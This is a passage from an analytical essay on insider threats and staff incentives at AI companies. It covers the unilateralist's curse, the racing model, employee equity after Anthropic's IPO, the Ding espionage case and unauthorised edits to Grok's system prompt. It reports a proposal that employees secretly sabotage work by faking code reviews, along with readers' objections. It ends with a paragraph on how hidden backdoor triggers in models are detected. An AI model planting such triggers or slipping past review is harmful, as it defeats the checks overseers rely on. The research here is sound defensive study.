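or about 65%. Each researcher is right nine times out of ten, but the outcome depends on whichever of them is most optimistic about leaking. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar problem of the *winner's curse*. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

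If a leak required two willing people, the chance of at least two of the ten misjudging it would be about 26%. If it required a majority, the chance would be about one in 6,800. So the researchers could avoid most of the danger by agreeing not to act against the group's judgement. Bostrom and his co-authors call this a *principle of conformity*.

Requiring everyone's consent is dangerous too. Suppose one of the ten wants to warn the public about a real hazard, and each of the other nine has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the warning harmful. If any of them can veto it, the group will suppress the warning about 61% of the time.

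The 65% chance of a harmful leak also assumes that the ten researchers make mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would fall to 10%, but consulting each other would be useless, because whenever one wrongly thought a leak was a good idea, the others would agree. A company that hires people with the same beliefs from the same small community may be closer to this than it realises.

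History partly supports critics of the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes the 2016 paper's admission that it isn't clear the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. An earlier version, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, acknowledged that the principle might have required Galileo to give up his work on the motion of the Earth. Loyalty and fear of punishment already hold dissenters back, so another reason to conform could make matters worse. One reader of the critique noticed that the argument assumes everyone is judging the common good. Many officials who kept quiet about the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971, had helped carry out the policies it described, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak was wrong.

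When an employee of an AI company wants to report that an executive hid a failed test, colleagues who own shares in the company aren't neutral judges, so their silence should count for little. If the employee is considering publishing a model's weights, the fact that nobody else has done so should count for much more, because publication can't be undone and several disinterested colleagues may have good reasons against it.

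Another reader summed up a sensible compromise as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people should form their own opinions and then combine them before doing anything drastic. Davis could claim some support from this, because researchers need to talk to combine their opinions. If they are not allowed to ask what their colleagues are working on, one of them can decide alone to take a step that five others have already considered and rejected.

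### Whether to stop doing good work

In 2026 a dispute broke out over what employees owe a company whose leaders they no longer trust. *OpenAI employees* angrily criticized OpenAI for agreeing to military work that, according to the author, Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. Others said OpenAI's staff had a duty to resign. The author thought they could stay, but should stop doing good work, and suggested that they overlook bugs, pretend to review AI-written code, and relax in pointless meetings. If OpenAI eventually fired them, the author expected them to find other jobs easily.

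Many readers objected. One suggested that such an employee had agreed, with the person who hired them, to work in OpenAI's interests, and let their colleagues believe every day that they were all on the same team. This reader thought that every contract contains an unwritten promise not to use it to harm the other side. An employee who has lost faith in the company can keep that promise by resigning, which most people at OpenAI can afford to do.

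Others disagreed, saying that an engineer agrees to do certain work for pay but doesn't promise to share the chief executive's view of what is good for the company. The engineer might be loyal to the team, or to OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. The author added that OpenAI's leaders had broken the bargain first by turning a philanthropic project into a business. The critic accepted this as a fair point but thought the post should have made it, because anyone could write the same call for sabotage against any unpopular organisation. Someone else warned that in a long conflict it always feels as if the other side is doing the betraying, and reminded the author about corrupted hardware.

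Some readers wanted to separate secret sabotage from *work-to-rule*, in which employees do only what their contracts require. Unions have long used it as an open form of protest. Unlike workers who refuse unpaid extra tasks, an engineer who pretends to have checked some code deceives everyone who relies on the check.

That deception would be especially dangerous at an AI company. A two-person rule doesn't work if the second person only pretends to review a change, and a bug that nobody reports may be in a safeguard. One commenter expected some employees to stop working properly and others not to, which would make OpenAI's systems less safe without slowing the company down. Another disagreed about the speed, arguing that the worse the leading companies function, the longer the world has before AGI. Even if that is right, a protester can't limit the damage to the work that speeds up AI.

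The commenter who wanted people to prove their benevolence by making sacrifices also thought they needed to be trustworthy. Other people can't tell whether altruists care about them, so they need to know that altruists keep promises even to people they don't much care about. Rotblat showed this trustworthiness when he left the Manhattan Project without giving away its secrets. A company has good reason to want people like him, but it can't expect them to stay if it abandons the purpose they joined for. When someone like him resigns, the company also has one fewer person inside to object, and it chooses the replacement.

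## Whether researchers' interests diverge from safety

Rotblat had to choose between his job and his principles. AI researchers may seem not to face that choice, because an AI catastrophe would probably kill them too. If so, even a selfish researcher would want the system to be safe, and a company would have less reason to constrain its staff or look for altruists.

### The argument from shared survival

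People who argue this way often think AI companies are dangerous, but they blame mistakes, not selfishness. They reason that executives can't use their money if AI kills them, and that money may not matter much if they survive and AI provides plenty for everyone. The head of an AI company therefore gains nothing by gambling with human survival, and any who do must have misjudged the danger. The remedy would be to explain the danger to them.

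People at AI companies might accept a slightly higher risk of being killed by an AI system if the reward were large enough, like the selfish engineer tempted to sell a secret. Hardly anyone would switch on a system they were certain would kill them, but people at these companies face small changes in an uncertain risk.

An illustrative sum shows the difference this makes. Suppose an engineer values their own life at $10 million. They wouldn't agree to die for that amount, but they would accept a one in 10,000 chance of death for about $1,000. If skipping a safety test raises the chance of a fatal catastrophe by 0.01%, the private cost to the engineer is

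0.0001 × $10,000,000 = $1,000.

At the same value per life, the cost to all eight billion people is $8 trillion.

The engineer gains only the amount by which the decision raises the value of their shares. If skipping the test brings a release forward and raises the company's value by 0.1%, an engineer with $1 million in shares gains $1,000 and breaks even. One with $40 million gains $40,000. If the engineer values a partner and two children as much as themselves, the engineer's cost rises only to $4,000.

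But the engineer doesn't need to be very altruistic to refuse. If they give each stranger's life a millionth of the weight of their own, the strangers add $8 million to the cost, far more than $40,000. People rarely multiply small concerns by billions, though, and the engineer also has to believe the 0.01% figure. Someone who stands to gain from a release can easily persuade themselves that the test was unnecessary. In that case the engineer is mistaken, as the argument from shared survival holds, but self-interest helped cause the mistake, and explanation alone may not correct it.

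Critics of the argument also doubt that money and power would stop mattering if AI went well. A future with plenty for everyone could still be very unequal, and whoever controlled the first very powerful system might control much else. Researchers who expect AI to cure diseases they would otherwise die of may also have a selfish reason to hurry, especially if they are old.

The argument also covers only disasters that would harm the person who causes them. An engineer who sells a model's weights may expect the buyer to use them for ordinary business, and an executive who gives a model a secret loyalty expects to benefit from it, so fear of extinction does little to restrain either of them.

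### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

Competition can also lead people to risk their own survival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

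A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, cutting safety is the main way to overtake a rival.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, instead of watching an equally careful rival win, is worth *se* to the team, so it expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has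 made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams take the greatest risks. In the other, every team's capability is public. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second most capable team, divided by *e*, again up to 1, so it takes great risks when its rival is close.

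With *μ* set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge, depending on the enmity and on how much capability matters.

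Every team in this model understands the danger, and a disaster is the worst outcome for the team that causes it. The teams still cut safety unless *e* is 0 or capability matters enough. A shared interest in survival therefore can't guarantee caution among people who care who wins. Their reasons may be unselfish, since altruists who think a rival would misuse AI also have a high *e*.

### From teams to individuals

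Some of this applies to colleagues inside one company. Two researchers who want the same promotion are in a small race, and the one who runs an extra test may lose. The result about weak teams plausibly applies too, because a researcher who doubts their own ability has more to gain from cutting corners than one who expects to win.

An employee's choice usually affects the chance of catastrophe far less than a whole team's choice does, so fear for their own life restrains them less. Colleagues also have an employer who can make them all run the same test, so that nobody falls behind by being cautious. Companies have no comparable authority above them unless governments provide one or the companies make an agreement that holds. Rules on staff can therefore stop a race between colleagues without slowing the race between companies.

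The finding about information gives a company some reason to hide its progress from rivals, but none to hide projects from colleagues, as MIRI did. Armstrong and his co-authors also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

### What staff stand to gain

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that the company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, in IBTimes Australia, put their combined stake at about $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each. In the illustrative calculation, someone with that average stake would gain $44,000 from skipping the test, against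 a private cost of $1,000.

Individual holdings vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that 96% hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, which they have already earned. Both estimates come from models, because the company's filing doesn't list individual holdings. Early staff gained the most. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that options on $1 million of stock granted to an employee in 2024 would now be worth about $66 million on average once they vest, and that each of the seven founders has more than $20 billion.

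OpenAI also pays very well. Its stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees, the highest average of any technology startup in history according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). In 2024 OpenAI arranged for roughly 400 current and former employees to sell up to $10 million each in shares to SoftBank (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*). The limit rose to $30 million in the next sale, in October 2025. More than 600 people reportedly took part, and about 75 reached the limit (Smalera, 2026, *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*).

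Calcalist reported that Meta pushed pay up further in the summer of 2025 by offering exceptionally large packages to recruit senior staff from OpenAI, Apple and other companies. Pay and benefits at OpenAI were expected to reach 46% of revenue in a year, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook in the year before each went public.

Large equity holdings give people a reason to stay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving. But this incentive comes mainly from unvested equity, because people can normally keep vested equity when they resign. Of the $119 billion in paper gains on Anthropic's options at the end of September, about $73 billion had vested. A 2024 dispute at OpenAI, however, concerned exit terms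 that put even vested equity at risk.

Vested shares still tie an employee's wealth to the company's reputation. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the next results. After that, most have to set the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before a sale, and in many cases 60, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The policy should reduce insider trading and let executives speak more openly to staff. It also prevents an employee who discovers an alarming test result from selling quickly before the public hears of it. If they report the result and the share price falls, their own shares lose value.

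Giving the money away doesn't remove this conflict. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic gives three more shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares could pledge $5 million, and the match would bring the total to $20 million. If the share price fell by 10% before the charities sold, they would lose $2 million. An employee who cares about those charities therefore has an unselfish reason to want the price to stay high.

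### What signing a letter shows

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI which automates AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development. More than 1,200 people signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

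The letter's signatories described the danger in public and mostly went on working, so ignorance of the danger is probably not the only reason people at these companies take risks. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible even if a slower arrival would be best for humanity, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. Jain clearly says that interests diverge, but he is describing companies and countries rather than individual researchers, and his signature suggests that his own views differed from what he took to be his employer's interest.

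Signing the open letter carried little risk, especially for an employee whose own chief executive also signed. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with the idea of potentially pacing development, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The request was also modest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised the organisers for asking only for preparations and for leaving out the full extent of the threat, so that people with different views could sign. One signatory from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

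Under the racing model, even a selfish employee might sign the letter. A company that slows down alone falls behind, whereas an agreement that slows every company lowers the danger and leaves their order roughly the same. People who want both to survive and to win could therefore support the letter. We can't tell from it how many signers would accept a slowdown that cost them money.

The letter also doesn't represent everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ more than 9,000 people, so even if every signatory worked there, about seven in eight of their staff would not have signed. Some who didn't sign may have disagreed, while others may not have seen the letter or may dislike signing letters.

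### What leaving shows

Resigning can cost much more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. The company went public about ten weeks later. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

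In a post that Yeniçağ printed in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon gave two explanations of why people keep building systems they fear. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. The first explanation supports the idea that people are mistaken, and the second is closer to the racing model, in which people accept a known risk because they think a rival's victory would be worse. He blamed neither group's conduct on greed. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what pressure would lead it to do later.

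One resignation shows that a person can put safety ahead of a large expected gain, but not how common such people are. Mills observed that other researchers who left over safety, particularly from Google, resigned after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. They may have had the same motives as Coxon, but their departures are weaker evidence of sacrifice.

People who leave are also likely to differ from those who stay. If 10% of a company's staff would give up a fortune over safety and half of them resign, only about 5% of the remaining staff would do so. The company then fits its critics' description better, although nobody who remains has changed. Staying isn't proof of greed, however, because some of those who stay believe, like Shlegeris's ten, that they can reduce the danger from inside. An outsider can't easily distinguish them from colleagues who are waiting for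 their shares.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a paper whose authors think most AI safety researchers are genuinely concerned about powerful AI, but warn that this concern can lead researchers to see too much in evidence that AI systems are going rogue. Safety researchers also often have friends, partners and former colleagues at the companies they assess, and their funding comes from a small circle of donors. Pay draws them towards industry, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Researchers can therefore have reasons both to exaggerate a danger and to play it down.

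### Who has the most to gain from risk

For an ordinary engineer, the conflict of interest over catastrophic risk is real but probably small in most daily decisions. Few of these decisions change the company's value by anywhere near 0.1%, so owning shares gives the engineer little reason to skip a particular test. A deadline or a manager's approval may matter more. The conflict is much larger when the engineer considers reporting a problem that could delay a major release, or resigning before their equity vests.

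Founders and senior executives make decisions that do change a company's value. If one of them holds $20 billion in shares, a 0.1% rise is worth $20 million to them. Even if they valued their own life at $1 billion, a 0.01% risk of catastrophe would cost them only $100,000 by the same method. The method is crude, and someone so rich may hardly notice another $20 million, but the gap between the financial gain and the cost of the risk is widest for the people with the most control over safety. Equity can't explain everything they do, though. Altman held no shares in OpenAI and drew a salary of about $76,000 when Fore wrote about the company's pay, so any selfish reason he had to hurry would have to be something else, such as power or reputation.

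Wealth may also make some people more independent. An early employee who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to oppose a dangerous release, while a recent hire with the same worries still has a fortune to lose. The employees best able to object may therefore be those who have worked with the founders longest, and they may struggle to believe their old colleagues would act recklessly.

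## What security measures on staff have stopped and missed

Security measures on staff mainly target people who steal, leak or tamper. AI companies have only a few years' experience of stopping such people, while armies, intelligence services and biological laboratories have decades. The measures do little about the old friendships and large shareholdings that can make it hard for employees to object to a dangerous decision.

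### What AI companies promise to stop

Much of the discussion about security at AI companies uses a scale from the American research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It defines five levels of security by which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough limit of their effort |
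|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

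RAND put insiders in the same group as criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider has much less money and expertise than a gang but may already have the access a gang would spend months trying to get. RAND gives the example of an insider who is a senior member of the research team. If a foreign intelligence service recruited that researcher, the company would presumably need security level 4 or 5.

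RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about how feasible some of the more exotic attacks were but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND advised companies to immediately start reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Its security levels are also expert judgements, and nobody has compared the number of thefts at level 2 companies with the number at level 3 companies.

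Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard has the same number as RAND's third level but covers fewer insiders. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. According to Anthropic, these protections should hold against sophisticated non-state attackers. Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders.

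That version of the policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against other insiders. The standard therefore covered a salesperson who tried to break into those systems, but not an engineer who already worked on them or, apparently, an executive who could request access. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop people like that engineer.

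Anthropic called the amendment minor. The amendment was at least candid, since a company shouldn't claim that it can stop its own engineers if it can't do so reliably. Despite the exclusion, Anthropic did take precautions against them. It required two people to authorise access to the weights, and it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic acknowledged that its first attempt at ASL-3 would almost certainly not be perfect. It replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

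A limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights because they are so large. Suppose they take up two terabytes and the company lets out at most one megabyte per second. Copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit does almost nothing to protect an idea for training a better model, since a page of text would get through in a fraction of a second and a researcher could simply remember the idea.

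*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to this kind of knowledge. The experts consulted for it worried most about ordinary human contact, such as casual conversations and conference talks in which employees reveal more than they intend. Former employees were another risk, which even an amateur could exploit.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already have the measures for the first two levels. Level 3 adds an insider-threat programme and formal rules for classifying information. At levels 4 and 5, researchers might work in isolated buildings, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Some of this would probably require government help.

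Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended roughly level 2 for models that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. It also warned that these measures would achieve much less if other developers didn't adopt them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for stronger security, including limits on access and independent audits, for any model the company rated "High" in a dangerous capability. Neither document gives enough information for an outsider to work out how many people can access a model's weights today.

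The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had made security in its offices much stricter. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared spaces. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without explicit approval. The rule about conversations resembles MIRI's, although OpenAI's staff at least knew the project existed. In 2026 the company dismissed the three safety staff it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information.

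Vetting seems less developed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, listed vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities as work still to be done. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security. Developers now also count their own AI agents among the insiders who might act against them.

### Nineteen months at Google

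Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes Google's many security measures at the time, including guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and software that logged data transfers. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as an employee logging in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Google trained its staff to protect secrets and made them sign agreements to do so.

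Prosecutors alleged that Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He took more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's specialised chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI. The charges didn't concern the weights of any model.

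During this period Ding discussed a senior job with a young Chinese technology company and later founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. At his trial, prosecutors said he had asked a former intern to scan his badge at Google while he was in China, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

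Google caught part of this. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, and a Google investigator questioned him within six days. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy of Google's information. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, and Google seems not to have looked for them.

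Google found the uploads about three weeks later. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company, it locked his laptop and searched the records of his network activity. The monitoring system had kept the evidence, but nobody had examined it until then, more than 19 months after the first upload and nearly eight months after the last one in that series.

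Even this late discovery may have prevented some harm. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI carried out its first search the day before. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. That may be true, but Google couldn't have relied on it, because since 2022 the files had been in an account he controlled.

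In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that Google didn't protect the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government, they said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google's confidentiality labels made little sense. The indictment had described the trade secrets as restricted to staff whose jobs required them, though both claims could be true of different documents. The jury must have thought Google's precautions reasonable, but the law requires much less than a company should want for technology it hopes to keep from every rival. If the figure of 160,000 is right, so many people could have leaked those files that Google probably had little reason to expect them to stay secret.

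In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He considered the usual range of zero to six months too lenient (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

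An engineer who looked only at the ten-year maximum for each trade-secret count would greatly overestimate the likely punishment. Ding still lost his career at Google, and the US government has sanctioned his business network. But a year in prison may not do much to deter someone who expects to found a valuable company and thinks detection is unlikely.

Google had already lost secrets to an insider. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in its self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server before he left. He pleaded guilty to one count, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months, calling it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him the following January. Waymo, as the project is now called, said its suspicions grew when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email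 showing a rival's circuit board. In both cases Google kept records that could help prove a theft, but it learned how serious the problem was only from outside information.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A person can also misuse access without taking anything. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok follows written instructions called a system prompt. Changing the prompt is much easier than retraining the model and can alter millions of answers at once.

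In February 2025 users noticed that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone. The company reversed it.

A more serious change followed on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation early that morning, bypassing its review process. It promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts so that anyone could inspect them.

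These measures were sensible, and publishing the prompts was the most unusual because it let people outside xAI check its work. But xAI didn't publicly name the person responsible for the May change or explain how they had avoided review, so outsiders can't tell whether a junior employee found a gap in the review or a senior one could ignore it.

A review requirement can stop employees from making unauthorised changes, but it gives little protection against bad changes that the reviewers approve. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. This time xAI blamed a software update, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extreme posts by users. It didn't claim that anyone had acted without permission.

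People noticed all of this quickly because Grok gave its strange answers in public. They would have had much more trouble noticing a secret loyalty that affected only a few important decisions, or a model that gave slightly worse safety advice to one group of users.

### Lessons from guards and spies

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected failures from organisations with far stricter security than any AI company. They wrote that insiders committed or helped with every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The guide lists ten mistakes to avoid, starting with the assumption that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations.

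Several of Bunn and Sagan's warnings match what happened at Google and xAI. They observed that staff don't always follow security rules, and that insiders often know the rules well enough to work around them. The intern who allegedly scanned Ding's badge may have thought of it as a small favour, but it would have undermined a system for comparing where employees were with where they logged in.

They also warned against assuming that conspiracies are impossible. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi was among the most carefully protected people in the country, but two of her bodyguards killed her in 1984. A rule requiring two people to be present would not have saved her, because the two bodyguards were working together.

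In other failures, people saw warnings but didn't act on them. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, colleagues had noticed his alarming statements and poor work, but the Army kept promoting him. No single colleague knew about all the warning signs, and several had reasons to leave the problem to somebody else. In a much milder case, Google caught an employee moving files to a personal account in December 2023 and accepted his explanation.

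Bunn and Sagan learned a great deal about how security fails, but their method can't show how often it works, because they chose cases where something had gone wrong. That would leave out a guard who followed every rule for 30 years while nothing was stolen.

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for a US Defense Department research centre, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2007. Money was a common motive, especially among those who began in the 1980s. Among those who began after 1990, loyalty to another country or cause was a more common motive than before. About two thirds of this later group volunteered, and 80% received no payment.

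Some of the 80% may have wanted money but been caught at the first attempt, before they could collect it. Herbig's study also covers only people whom investigators found, and well-paid professionals may be better at avoiding detection. Still, checks on debts and unexplained wealth would probably miss many of these volunteers. So would a programme that only teaches staff to recognise foreign recruiters, since most of the later spies didn't wait for a recruiter to approach them.

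Ding fits the older pattern better, because he seems to have wanted his own business. An AI company should expect that some employees could be tempted by a start-up, and that others, like the atomic spies at Los Alamos, could decide that their employer has too much power.

### Whether vetting can predict misconduct

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had helped investigators analyse the letters. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where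 the anthrax had come from.

If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, then the attacker was a trusted, qualified insider. Ivins had a long history of psychological problems and had described frightening thoughts in emails to a colleague. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that the Army would have had grounds to deny him a security clearance if it had known about his past, which suggests that more thorough checks might have kept him away from anthrax.

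The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether to require such checks at every laboratory that handled the most dangerous germs and toxins. In 2009 the board advised against a new national programme of psychological and behavioural screening. It found little evidence that these methods could predict who would misuse dangerous materials. It preferred to keep the existing background checks and encourage laboratory staff to watch for worrying behaviour among colleagues.

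The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose that 10,000 people have access to dangerous materials and that five of them would eventually misuse it. Suppose also that a test identifies 80% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 5% of the others, which would be very good for a test of future behaviour. It would flag four dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is then

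4 / (4 + 500) ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%. An employer that dismissed everyone the test flagged would lose more than 120 harmless people for each dangerous one, and would still employ the fifth.

The same test could be useful if the consequences were milder. The employer might give all 504 people a second interview, or have a colleague present when they handle the most dangerous samples. The board's finding is therefore a stronger argument against relying on vetting to exclude people than against vetting in general. Some vetting also involves checking existing facts rather than making predictions. For example, an AI company might ask whether an applicant secretly owns a competing business, and Ding's case shows why that matters.

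The board's doubts are more serious for an AI company than for a biology laboratory. Biologists had decades of experience with dangerous germs and at least one terrible case to study. AI companies have very few known cases of serious sabotage by an employee, so nobody could check whether a psychological test for identifying saboteurs worked.

### Acts that nobody counts

A security measure that works often leaves no evidence. If an engineer considers copying the weights but gives up because a second person has to approve the transfer, the case doesn't appear in any statistics. A company with no thefts may also have loyal staff, or nothing that anyone wanted to steal.

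There may also have been thefts that no one discovered. RAND's national security experts said the public never hears about the great majority of attacks by the most capable states, and many sophisticated intruders stay hidden for years. Google took 19 months to find uploads that its own systems had recorded, and it might have taken much longer if Ding had not spoken at a public event.

This makes it hard to tell from the number of known cases whether security is improving. Suppose insiders at AI companies commit 40 thefts in a decade and the companies discover a quarter of them, or 10. In the next decade, better measures halve the number of thefts to 20 and raise the share discovered to three quarters, or 15. The number of known thefts would rise by 50% even though security had improved.

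Tampering with a model may be even harder to count than theft. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence community research programme to find hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. One approach looked for statistical oddities in the weights, but it became much less effective as models grew. Another, probably the most successful in the programme, worked backwards to find the trigger. But it needs a lot of computing power, and large language models accept so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods become impractical.

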